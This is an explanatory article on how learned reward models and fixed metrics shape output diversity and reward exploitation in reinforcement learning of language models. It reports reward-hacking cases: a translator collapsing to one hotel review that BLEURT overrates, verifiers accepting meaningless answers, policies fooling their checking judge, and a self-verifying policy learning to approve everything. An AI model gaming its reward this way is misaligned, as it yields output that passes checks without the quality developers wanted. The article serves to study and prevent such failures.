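# Learned Reward Models and Fixed Metrics: How Each Affects the Diversity of a Policy's Outputs and the Exploitation of Its Reward

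## What is a learned reward, and how does it differ from a fixed metric?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and making the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of language models use it late in training, once a model can write fluently and follow instructions. The score is the *reward*, and the model being trained is the *policy*, since it gives a probability distribution over possible outputs for each prompt.

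Training needs far more scores than people could give by hand, so developers automate the scoring. One option is a fixed metric, a hand-written program such as a check that the final answer to a maths problem matches the answer key. The other is a learned reward, a second model that developers train to predict how good an output is. Either way, the score is a *proxy reward* that stands in for the *true reward*, the quality the developer wants.

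Learned rewards and fixed metrics are both used in well-known training methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a learned reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method to problems whose goals are hard to specify. RLHF became famous with ChatGPT. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned model with an automatic check. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), the name RLVR comes from the Tülu 3 training recipe, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 popularized the approach.

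### The training loop

In each round of training, the policy receives a prompt and produces several outputs. The reward function scores each output. The training program compares each score with the average, then adjusts the policy's parameters to make above-average outputs more probable and below-average ones less so. The next round samples from the changed policy, and training often runs for hundreds or thousands of rounds.

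Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, write the goal as maximising the expected reward, J(θ) = E[R(x, y)], where x is the prompt, y an output sampled from the policy π, and θ the policy's parameters. The direction in which to move the parameters is

∇J(θ) = E[ R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ].

Subtracting an average from R leaves this expectation unchanged and makes the estimate less noisy. The formula uses the reward only as a number, so the update doesn't need the derivative of the reward function. A developer can therefore replace a unit test with a neural network without changing the rest of the training loop. One limit of the method is that it scores only the outputs the policy samples.

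Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), is one of the two dominant algorithms for training the policy. It limits the size of each update by removing the incentive to move the ratio of new to old probabilities outside a narrow band around 1. It also trains a critic, a separate network that estimates the reward the policy can expect from a partial output, and uses that estimate to judge what counts as above average.

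Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), keeps the band and drops the critic. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and gives each one the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

If two of eight answers are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25. Each right answer then gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If all eight earn the same score, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing.

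Many training recipes add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from the *reference policy*, the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The objective becomes expected reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two policies, and the policy that maximizes it has an exact formula. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference policy. Some recent work on reasoning sets β to zero.

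### Kinds of reward

The oldest fixed metrics for text count overlapping words. BLEU, designed for machine translation, measures how many of an output's short word sequences also occur in a human translation. ROUGE, common in summarisation, measures how much of a human summary's wording appears in the output. Both give partial credit, but a good paraphrase can score badly because they reward matching wording.

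Answer matching suits questions with one short correct answer. A program extracts the final answer from a specified place, standardizes its notation and compares it with the reference answer by matching strings, checking that the numbers agree within a tolerance, or testing whether the expressions are algebraically equivalent. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an answer-matching reward combined with an equally weighted reward for following the required format.

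For code, the scoring program runs the output against unit tests, so the result is only as reliable as the tests. Gupta and Joshi report that expanding the tests for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, 80-fold cut measured success by as much as 28.9%. Formal proof checkers such as Lean are stricter because they accept only valid derivations. But Lean checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may be a mistranslation of the original problem.

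Among learned rewards, the standard one in RLHF is the preference-trained reward model. Annotators see two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one. The model R then learns to give the winner, y_w, a higher number than the loser, y_l, under an assumption known as the Bradley-Terry model:

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ( R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, summed over the annotators' choices. When two outputs have equal scores, the model predicts an even split, and when the scores differ by 2, it predicts that the higher-scoring output wins 88% of the time. These predictions depend only on the gap between scores, so adding 10 to every score for a prompt changes none of them. A score of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, and no fixed score marks an output as acceptable.

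A language-model judge needs no special training. The developer gives a general-purpose model instructions, perhaps with a list of criteria, and uses its grade as the reward. A learned verifier has the narrower task of deciding whether an answer is correct. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) separates *discriminative* verifiers, which output a score directly, from *generative* ones, which write a critique or judgement as text. Either kind may check only the final answer or each step of the reasoning.

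A discriminator learns to distinguish the policy's outputs from demonstrations, such as texts by human experts. The policy receives a high reward when the discriminator classifies its output as a demonstration. This method requires a collection of good examples, but no preference labels or answer key.

### One answer, two verdicts

Suppose the answer key for a geometry problem lists 90° and the policy writes 0.5π, which is the same angle. A simple rule that converts both strings to numbers compares 90 with 1.571 and rejects the answer.

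Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, use this pair to illustrate the weakness of rules, and they document a similar real case. The answer key gave π/4, the policy answered 45°, and the rule rejected the answer. A small reasoning model, used as a verifier, multiplied 45 by π/180, got π/4 and accepted the answer. The rule's rejection of a correct answer is called a *false negative*.

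A programmer could repair the rule with one line that converts degrees to radians, but the rule would fail again if a policy wrote "a right angle". The learned verifier doesn't need that line, but there is no clear limit to what it will accept. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a verifier for this task, then submitted meaningless symbols, such as a lone "{", as answers. The verifier accepted them 29.5% of the time. A string comparison would have avoided all of these *false positives*. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) reports a milder case, in which o3, a strong general model, gave credit for sets of solutions that were only partly correct.

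The choice between a rule and a learned verifier matters more for some kinds of answers than for others. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), policies trained with a rule performed about as well as policies trained with a learned verifier when the training answers were mostly numbers or simple expressions, but their performance differed widely when the answers were complex mathematical objects.

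### Four properties that people run together

"Learned" is often used to mean that a reward changes during training, gives graded scores, and works without an answer key. These properties are separate, and actual rewards have different combinations of them.

| Reward | Origin | During policy training | Score | What it compares against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | hand-written | unchanging | graded | reference text |
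| Answer matching | hand-written | unchanging | binary | reference answer |
| Unit tests | usually hand-written | unchanging | binary, or share of tests passed | test suite |
| Proof checker | hand-written | unchanging | binary | formal statement |
| Preference-trained reward model | learned | usually frozen | graded | nothing |
| Learned verifier with a key | learned | usually frozen | usually binary | reference answer |
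| Language-model judge | learned | usually frozen | either | nothing, or a list of criteria |
| Discriminator | learned | usually co-trained | graded | demonstrations |

One training run can combine learned and rule-based rewards. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes rules for mathematics and code, a learned reward that compared free-form responses with a known answer, and a learned reward that used no reference answer for tasks such as creative writing. The terminology is also inconsistent. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) notes that some authors use "verifiable rewards" to mean rule-based ones, while others now apply the term RLVR to training in which a language model does the checking.

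In standard RLHF, as Shen and colleagues explain, the policy and the critic are updated together while the reward model stays frozen. A frozen reward model is a fixed function that gives the same prompt and output the same score throughout training. The most common contrast, between a "moving" learned reward and a "static" metric, is therefore usually mistaken. Some learned rewards are co-trained with the policy. For example, *DeepSeekMath* tried retraining its reward model on the policy's new outputs, mixed with 10% of older data. A frozen learned reward differs from a fixed metric in the shape of its errors and the shape of its scores.

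Fixed metrics and learned rewards can make different errors. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, in which a rule rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. Learned verifiers often err towards acceptance, but one learned reward model for mathematics wrongly accepted only 2.0% of answers and wrongly rejected 39.2%.

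Hand-written checkers make their own kinds of errors. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote correct answers in ways guaranteed to preserve their meaning and found that four widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Many were rejected only because of a trailing full stop. One checker accepted 10,001 when the answer was 10,000, because its tolerance grew with the size of the number. A programmer can trace a fault like that to a line of code and fix it, whereas a learned verifier's faults are spread across its weights and are usually found by trying inputs.

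Error rates alone do not predict how much a reward's errors will harm training. Random errors would multiply the learning signal by J = 1 − (false positive rate) − (false negative rate), which is about 0.90 for the MATH-500 rule and 0.50 for the language-model verifier. This would mostly slow training. But many errors are systematic, meaning they depend on some feature of the output, such as a keyword or an odd format, and a policy can learn to produce that feature.

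Learned rewards and fixed metrics also differ in the scores they give. When a binary check gives eight wrong answers a score of zero each, GRPO learns nothing from them. A graded reward model still ranks the eight, so GRPO can move the policy toward the higher-scoring answers even when the task is too hard for it. This happens whether or not the scores reflect differences in quality.

### Measuring diversity and exploitation

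Researchers measure the variety of a policy's outputs in several ways, and the measures can disagree. *Entropy*, −Σ p log p, measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability. A policy that uses two methods equally often has an entropy of 1 bit over methods, and one that uses the same method 99% of the time has 0.08 bits. Nobody can list all the texts a language model might write, so researchers usually average the entropy of its next-word predictions. This average reflects variety in wording as well as in substance, so a policy that phrases one argument in a hundred ways can score higher than one that gives two different arguments in stock phrases. Gupta and Joshi advise against relying on entropy as a sign of healthy training.

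Counting distinct solutions comes closer to measuring differences in substance, provided there is a sensible rule for when two solutions are the same. For example, two programs may differ in every line but implement the same algorithm.

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Given n samples of which c are correct, the usual estimate is 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C counts combinations. A policy that always solves half the problems and never solves the others scores 50% at every k. A policy that solves each problem 30% of the time scores 30% at k = 1 but 97% at k = 10. A policy can therefore become more reliable while the range of problems it can solve shrinks. Pass@k doesn't measure how the correct answers differ from each other, and it is useless for tasks where no answer is simply correct.

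For stories and summaries, researchers instead reduce each text to numerical features, such as its length, its sentiment or a vector representing its meaning, and compare the spread of those features with that of human writing or the reference policy's outputs. The result depends on which features they choose. All four measures also shift with the sampling temperature, which controls how random the outputs are, so researchers need to hold it constant for a fair comparison.

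Measuring exploitation, or reward hacking, requires a second score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the *proxy gap* as the true reward minus the proxy reward. The true reward can rarely be observed, so experimenters substitute a score they trust more than the proxy. Huang and colleagues sampled 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint and had GPT-4o, a much larger model, grade the policy's answers. Its grades agreed closely with those of human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). Controlled tasks allow an exact score instead. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses rules that a program can evaluate, so each output has both an exact score and a proxy score.

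A gap between the proxy reward and a trusted score is weak evidence of reward hacking by itself. A test suite that misses some errors inflates the reward from the first step, and Gupta and Joshi describe one such case in which the share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 steps. Stronger evidence is a proxy reward that rises while correctness falls, which *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) treats as the signature of reward hacking. This test works only if the trusted score remains reliable. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, policies trained against a reasoning judge learned to write outputs that also fooled the stronger judge used to check them.

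## What does a policy find under a learned reward that it does not find under a fixed metric?

Under a learned reward, a policy can find good outputs that a fixed metric would score badly, such as an accurate translation that uses different words from the reference. It can also find bad outputs that the reward model scores highly. What it finds depends on the reward model, the task and the length of training. The best evidence comes from experiments that trained the same starting model on both kinds of reward. Many of the early experiments were in machine translation.

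### BLEU and BLEURT in translation

BLEURT is a learned metric that compares a translation with a human reference. Its developers trained BERT, a pretrained language model, to predict several automatic scores, including BLEU, and then tuned it on human ratings of translations. Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, asked whether training on BLEURT improves translations or only produces meaningless text that BERT scores highly.

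The experiments started from ordinary translation models from German, Romanian, Russian and Japanese into English. For each source sentence, the model produced ten candidates, and training raised the probability of the highest-scoring candidate relative to the lowest-scoring one. One set of models trained on BLEURT and another on smoothed BLEU, a variant suited to single sentences.

| Into English from | BLEU at start | BLEU after training on smoothed BLEU | BLEU after training on BLEURT | BLEURT at start | BLEURT after training on smoothed BLEU | BLEURT after training on BLEURT |
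|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 30.2 | 31.0 | 28.9 | 0.167 | 0.164 | 0.195 |
| Romanian | 34.1 | 34.5 | 34.2 | 0.069 | 0.071 | 0.077 |
| Russian | 34.2 | 35.1 | 33.1 | 0.086 | 0.094 | 0.155 |
| Japanese | 28.8 | 28.9 | 20.8 | 0.154 | 0.174 | 0.202 |

Training on smoothed BLEU raised BLEU by less than one point in every pair. Training on BLEURT raised BLEURT by 11% to 80% but lowered BLEU in three of the four pairs. The BLEURT gains are small relative to the spread of scores. Scores for individual translations had a standard deviation of 0.48, and the 80% rise for Russian is only about a seventh of that.

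Crowd workers then compared the translations from German, Russian and Japanese. On adequacy, or how well a translation conveys the right meaning, they preferred the BLEURT-trained model in 24% of comparisons with the starting model and the starting model in 22%. The rest were ties. They preferred the model trained on smoothed BLEU to the same starting model by a wider margin, 26% to 16%. When they compared the two trained models directly, they preferred the BLEURT-trained one by 27% to 23%. Each percentage comes from at most 150 comparisons, so a two-point margin is about three translations.

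Shu and colleagues conclude that BLEURT training tends to improve adequacy and coverage (how much of the meaning a translation keeps). Their figures better support a weaker claim, that translations stayed about as good while their BLEU scores fell. Even in translation from Japanese, where BLEU dropped by 8 points, the BLEURT-trained model lost only narrowly on adequacy, 26% to 29%.

BLEU can miss an improvement in quality. In one example, the reference described scientific achievements as "recent". The starting model wrote "modern" and the BLEURT-trained model wrote "latest", which is closer in meaning to "recent". BLEU gives neither word any credit because neither appears in the reference.

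BLEU is also a weak training signal because it gives the same score to two candidates that differ only in words missing from the reference. The search that generated the candidates tends to produce near-copies, so such ties were common and the model learned little from many of the groups of ten.

### The hotel review that scored well as a translation of anything

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, tuned translation models on BLEU and on several model-based metrics, in both directions between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish. Their method generated 12 candidate translations per sentence and shifted probability towards those with higher scores.

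Training an English-to-German translator on BLEU did not raise BLEU, partly because the researchers had picked the starting model for its BLEU score. Training on BLEURT raised BLEURT by 15%, but BLEU fell to zero. The translator had converged on a few near-identical German hotel reviews, which it produced regardless of the source sentence. The most common one, which praises the hotel's location and helpful staff in slightly broken German, appeared 689 times among 3,003 test outputs. A version that differed by one capital letter appeared another 386 times.

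BLEURT gave this review a score of 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.90 when the reference was "a". Yan and colleagues call such a text a universal translation. They also measured entropy on the test set. The human translations had 11.55 bits, the highest possible for 3,003 sentences. The BLEURT-trained model's outputs had 6.58 bits, the same as an even choice among about 96 sentences.

A policy collapses like this only if BLEURT overrates some text and the policy already produces something like it, because training reinforces only what the policy samples. Hotel reviews were common in the translator's training data, so it already gave them some probability. Yan and colleagues suggest that the same kind of text also influenced BLEURT's training data, which would help explain the high scores.

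BLEURT remained a reliable reward for translation into English. Training raised BLEURT scores by only 0.3% to 1.7% and lowered BLEU by 1% to 7%, while other learned metrics rose. BLEURT peaked within 550 steps in all three directions into English, compared with 5,750 steps for English to German. This fits the results of Shu and colleagues, who studied only translation into English.

The hotel reviews can't explain the difference between translation directions, because the training corpus contained them in both languages. BLEURT may be more accurate for English, which would leave fewer errors for the policy to find, but the experiment did not test this.

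Training on two other learned metrics, COMET and UniTE, did not cause a collapse in any translation direction. From English to German, training on COMET raised the COMET score by 13% and cut BLEU by 15%, a far smaller loss than under BLEURT. Yan and colleagues also tested a form of UniTE that takes only the translation and the reference, and it didn't cause a collapse either. COMET also takes the source sentence as an input, which could help it penalize a hotel review given as the translation of a source about politics, but the UniTE result suggests that this may not explain why COMET avoided a collapse.

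A more likely cause is the pretrained model each metric is built on. COMET and UniTE both use XLM-RoBERTa, which was trained on text in many languages, while BLEURT uses BERT. No experiment isolated this factor. The evidence that COMET and UniTE are robust is also limited, because it is mostly that their scores rise together. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison would miss an error the two metrics share.

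Combining metrics prevented the collapse. When the researchers combined BLEURT with COMET or with BERTScore, which matches words by their representations in a pretrained model, the entropy of the outputs returned to 11.55 bits. A text that one metric scores too highly usually gets a low score from another.

### ROUGE and a reward model in summarisation

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) compared ROUGE with reward models they trained on human choices between summaries of Reddit posts. They sampled up to 2,048 summaries per post from one supervised model, kept the summary that scored highest under each reward, and had labellers judge the selected summaries. This selection method, called *best-of-N*, does not train the policy, so any difference in quality comes from the reward and not from the learning algorithm.

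As N grew in best-of-N sampling, summaries chosen by ROUGE stopped improving sooner than those chosen by any of the reward models, peaked at a substantially lower level of human preference, and then got worse faster. The researchers did not train a policy on ROUGE, but for reward models they found that best-of-N and reinforcement learning gave summaries of similar quality at the same average reward.

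ROUGE was also less useful for comparing summaries from a trained policy, which are the ones a reward has to score during training. When labellers compared two summaries from a supervised model, ROUGE gave the higher score to the one they preferred about 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When both summaries came from a policy trained on human feedback, the figure fell to 50%. The reward model still agreed with labellers on 62% of those pairs. Labellers agreed with each other on about 60%, so the reward model was close to the limit that human disagreement sets.

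The reward model could detect differences in meaning that barely affect word overlap. Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in summaries, so that the person who was left became the person who left. The swap keeps most of the words, but the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. The reward model was also biased towards longer summaries. When a human editor had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the edited version higher only 63% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76% of the time.

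### What newer translation experiments add

Researchers now train large language models to translate, usually with GRPO. Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MT-R1-Zero*, trained the Qwen2.5 models on about 13,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. They used three rewards: BLEU, a learned metric called COMETKiwi, and the sum of the two. COMETKiwi uses no reference and scores a translation against the source alone. The researchers also scored the results with XCOMET, a learned metric that was not part of any reward. These are the scores for the 7-billion-parameter model:

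| Reward | BLEU, English to Chinese | COMETKiwi, English to Chinese | XCOMET, English to Chinese | XCOMET, Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.1 | 63.4 | 69.8 | 85.0 |
| BLEU | 40.1 | 64.6 | 70.2 | 82.1 |
| COMETKiwi | 23.1 | 72.1 | 79.4 | 86.1 |
| Sum of both | 41.0 | 69.4 | 76.4 | 86.2 |

Training on BLEU raised the BLEU score by nine points for translation into Chinese but left XCOMET almost unchanged, and it lowered XCOMET for translation into English. The BLEU-trained policy translated literally, while the COMETKiwi-trained policy kept the meaning and moved away from the reference's wording. Training on the sum of the two rewards produced a higher BLEU score than training on BLEU alone in both directions. The margins are under one point, but they suggest that the learned reward led the policy to translations that matched the reference and that it had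 not found when trained on BLEU alone.

The difference also appeared in languages outside the training data. The COMETKiwi-trained policy averaged 82.4 on XCOMET across English to Japanese, German to English and German to Chinese, while the BLEU-trained policy averaged 76.6. The standard instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 78.5, higher than the BLEU-trained policy.

These results should be discounted somewhat, because XCOMET and COMETKiwi are closely related metrics that may both reward qualities human readers don't value, and because Feng and colleagues rely on automatic scores. A policy also tends to score better on the metric it was trained on, even when all the metrics are fixed. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) reports a test in which policies were trained to answer spoken questions with BLEU, ROUGE or METEOR, another word-matching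 score, as the reward. Each policy did best on its own metric, usually while doing worse on the others.

A fall in BLEU after training on a learned reward is therefore weak evidence that the policy got worse, and a rise in a related learned metric is weak evidence that it improved. *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps* (2026) makes the first point. Its translator, trained with rewards from COMET and language-model judges, scored lower on BLEU than supervised baselines, which the paper attributes partly to BLEU penalizing valid paraphrases.

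Mixed rewards also did well in *RIVAL* (2025), which trained an English–Chinese translator in several rounds. With a learned preference reward alone, COMETKiwi for translation into Chinese rose from 69.6 to 71.9 between the first and last rounds, while BLEU fell from 33.3 to 30.1. With a second, "quantitative" reward added, both scores rose, and BLEU reached 39.4. In mathematics, too, pairing a rule with a learned verifier can beat the rule alone.

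*RIVAL* reports less encouraging results on transfer to new languages. On English-to-German translation, which was outside the training domain, training with the learned reward alone lowered both scores from round to round.

### When BLEU does nearly as well

The best counter-evidence comes from general instruction following. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trained language models with GRPO on 5,000 prompts, most of them writing tasks. The reward came from an 8-billion-parameter reward model in one version and from BLEU against a reference answer in the other.

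| Starting model | Before training | Trained on BLEU | Trained on a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 44.6 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 33.8 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

The scores are averages over four benchmarks graded by a language model. Random rewards barely improved the 7B model (35.3), so the gain from BLEU was real. On creative tasks, where matching a single reference should do the most damage, the BLEU-trained 7B model scored 66.7 and the other 7B model scored 67.2. The BLEU-trained model also made more accurate factual claims on two of three question sets.

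Two of the paper's co-authors compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which. One rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good as the other model's in 67.5% of cases, and the other annotator did so in 52.5%. They agreed only moderately.

BLEU works here because a good reference answer contains much of what a good response needs. In one example, a user asked for the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The better response scored higher because it shared the two language labels and the figure 6.1 with the reference. BLEU's agreement with human preferences depended on the references. It was 74.2% with references from five language models, close to the reward model's 76.7%, but only 60.9% with references from one very small model, which is worse than always choosing the longer answer. Agreement was also poor in mathematics, where the same result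 can take many forms.

BLEU may have achieved more here than in the older translation experiments because the models started from different points. Yan and colleagues' translation models had already learned from reference translations, so training on BLEU could add little. Chang and colleagues began with models that had not had the usual instruction training, so moving towards the content and layout of a good answer improved them a lot. More than half of the pool of reference answers also came from language models such as ChatGPT, which had itself been trained on human preferences. The policy therefore probably picked up some of those learned preferences from the references, even though the metric was fixed.

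Some of the policies' habits came from neither reward. The BLEU-trained 7B model began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!", which appears in under 1% of the references. The model trained on the reward model began 35% with "Sure!". Chang and colleagues think that GRPO amplified a slight tendency the Qwen models already had.

### Scores must vary for the policy to learn

A reward can identify good outputs and still teach slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the outputs of the initial policy, both the proxy reward and the true reward rise slowly. The reason is visible in the policy gradient. Since subtracting the average reward leaves the gradient unchanged, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits its size for a single prompt:

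‖∇J‖ ≤ √Var(R) · √E‖∇ log π(y | x)‖².

If the rewards barely vary, the gradient is close to zero, however well the reward model ranks the outputs.

A reward model's accuracy in ranking outputs is separate from the variance of the scores it gives them. Suppose four outputs have true qualities of 1, 2, 3 and 4. A reward model that scores them 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 ranks them perfectly but gives a tiny gradient. Another that scores them 0, 2, 1 and 3 swaps the middle two but gives a much larger gradient in roughly the right direction. The paper concludes that a more accurate reward model isn't always better for training a policy. It also finds that the best reward model depends on the policy, since the same reward model can give one policy's outputs widely different scores and another's almost the same score.

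GRPO, however, divides each reward by the standard deviation of its group, so the perfect ranking above would produce the same advantages as if the scores had been 1, 2, 3 and 4. The division also enlarges differences that are only noise, so a reward model that can't distinguish between eight outputs still changes the policy.

Rescaling doesn't help when every score in a group is identical, as when a binary check rejects every attempt. If a policy solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight attempts will contain no correct solution. A graded reward can avoid this problem, whether learned or fixed. BLEU is graded, and it failed as a signal in Shu and colleagues' experiments only because so many candidates tied.

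### A learned checklist against an exact rule

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) used a task with an exact measure of success, which the comparisons so far lack. Their prompts contain requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit or a forbidden word. They trained one policy on the program's results and others on a learned substitute, then tested them all on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with the same kinds of requirement.

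For the learned reward, a language model turned each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. A second language model, the verifier, answered each question about the policy's response, and the reward was the share of "yes" answers. A response that met two of a prompt's three requirements therefore earned 2/3, whereas a strict check would have given it zero.

| Reward | IFEval | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
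|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 73.9 | 87.6 | 35.7 |
| Checklist, 20B verifier | 84.2 | 89.6 | 39.3 |
| Checklist, 120B verifier | 85.0 | 90.2 | 40.0 |
| Exact rule | 88.9 | 87.8 | 36.8 |

Training on the exact rule produced the higher IFEval score, as expected when the reward and the test use the same checks. The learned reward had no access to those checks but still produced about three-quarters of the rule's gain. To find the cause of the shortfall, Dash and colleagues replaced the generated checklists with lists of the true requirements. In shorter runs with the larger verifier, this raised the score from 84.0 to 86.6, compared with 87.2 for the exact rule. Most of the shortfall therefore came from poor checklists rather than wrong verdicts. The verifier still had to be competent, since training brought no improvement when the starting model judged the responses in place of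 a stronger model.

The order reversed on the two mathematics tests, although the training prompts contained no mathematics. The gains on AIME could be partly luck because the competition has only 30 problems a year, but MATH500 has 500 problems and its scores moved the same way. This may be because a learned verifier can judge content that the rule ignores. Dash and colleagues describe a prompt that asks for two science fiction books and a fixed closing phrase. The rule counts two items, finds the phrase and passes the response. A language model may reject it because the books listed, *1984* and *Brave New World*, are arguably political fiction. IFEval would count that rejection as an error, but the rejection pushes the policy to answer the actual question.

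Splitting the judgement into items also reduces noise. A single yes-or-no verdict can have a variance of up to 0.25, while the average of K independent verdicts has a variance of at most 1/(4K), or about 0.04 for six items. Real verdicts share some errors, so the actual reduction is smaller. The drawback of splitting is that incomplete responses earn partial credit.

With the 20B verifier, the checklist beat a single overall verdict by 84.2 to 80.8 on IFEval. With the 120B verifier, the single verdict came out slightly ahead, 85.6 to 85.0. The checklist's partial credit helped when the verifier's verdicts were noisy but made little difference when they were reliable.

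Dash and colleagues also tried making the policy its own verifier, using the same parameters for both jobs. The policy could then raise its reward either by writing better responses or by approving more of them, and training pushed it towards approving more. Its IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 in 400 steps, a failure the researchers call *always-yes collapse*. They prevented it by training the verifier on labelled examples and penalizing "yes" verdicts on responses that had failed. With these safeguards, the score reached 77.0 after 100 steps, a much smaller gain than with a separate verifier.

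## Why does training on a reward narrow a policy's outputs, and can that be avoided?

Training on a reward narrows a policy's outputs for two reasons. The policy that earns the most reward often produces a narrow range of outputs, and training tends to favor outputs that are already common, even when others score just as well. Both can happen even when the reward makes no errors. Several methods preserve more variety, mostly by giving rare good outputs more reward, and the reported loss in accuracy is usually small.

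### The best policy under a KL penalty

With a KL penalty, training maximizes the following quantity for each prompt:

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

Since R(y) equals β log exp(R(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β)] ).

The values in square brackets don't sum to 1, so they are not yet a probability distribution. Dividing them by their sum, Z, turns them into one:

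π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z, and J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Z doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best possible policy is therefore π*, and training with a KL penalty amounts to moving the policy towards it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* treats the reference policy as a prior and the reward as evidence that updates it.

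Dividing π*(y₁) by π*(y₂) removes Z and leaves the ratio of any two outputs:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] · exp( (R(y₁) − R(y₂)) / β ).

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) draw two consequences from this ratio in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. If the reference policy makes two outputs equally likely, the ratio of their probabilities grows exponentially with the difference in their scores. With β at 0.001, a common setting, even a lead of 0.1 makes one output about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. If two outputs earn the same score, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as under the reference policy, whatever the value of β.

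Suppose a prompt has three good answers, A, B and C, and the reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A binary check gives all three a score of 1, and a learned reward gives them 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9.

| Reward | β | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | – | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Binary check | any | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Learned reward | 1 | 59% | 32% | 9% |
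| Learned reward | 0.05 | 21% | 78% | 0.5% |
| Learned reward | 0.01 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

At β = 0.05, the learned reward multiplies B's weight relative to A's by e² (about 7.4) and divides C's by the same factor. The weights of A, B and C become 0.6, 2.22 and 0.014, which give the shares in the table.

A gap of 0.1 between two learned rewards is a slight preference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it predicts that annotators would choose B over A 52.5% of the time. At β = 0.01, however, the best policy gives B almost every time, and if the gap is only noise in the annotations, the policy loses two good answers and gains nothing. The binary check has a different weakness, which is that it leaves C at 10% however valuable C might be, whereas a learned reward can make a rare answer more likely, as it does with B.

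This contrast depends on whether the score is graded or binary, not on whether it is learned. BLEU, a fixed metric, would also separate answers that differ slightly in score, and a language-model judge that answers only "yes" or "no" would preserve the reference policy's proportions among answers that get the same verdict.

The penalty weight β determines whether a higher score or a higher reference probability counts for more. A and B are equally likely when β = 0.1 / ln 2, or about 0.144. A is more likely above that value, and B is more likely below it. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this kind of prediction in a simulation with two good regions, one scoring 0.75 and a rarer one scoring 1.0. They calculated that the policy would switch regions at β = 0.132, and the trained policy switched somewhere between 0.15 and 0.10.

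GRPO's rescaling of rewards weakens the penalty when scores are close together. For a group whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.08, the effect is roughly the same as multiplying β by 0.08.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum but concludes that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because every output keeps some probability. That probability can be too small to matter in practice. At β = 0.01, the best policy in the example would write C less than once in a billion attempts.

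### What happens when good answers tie

Without a penalty, infinitely many policies maximize a binary reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) points out that a policy that always gives the same correct answer earns as much as one that spreads its probability over all the correct answers. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that with binary rewards GRPO in effect maximizes arcsin(√p), where p is the chance of a correct answer, so its objective also doesn't depend on how p is divided among different correct answers.

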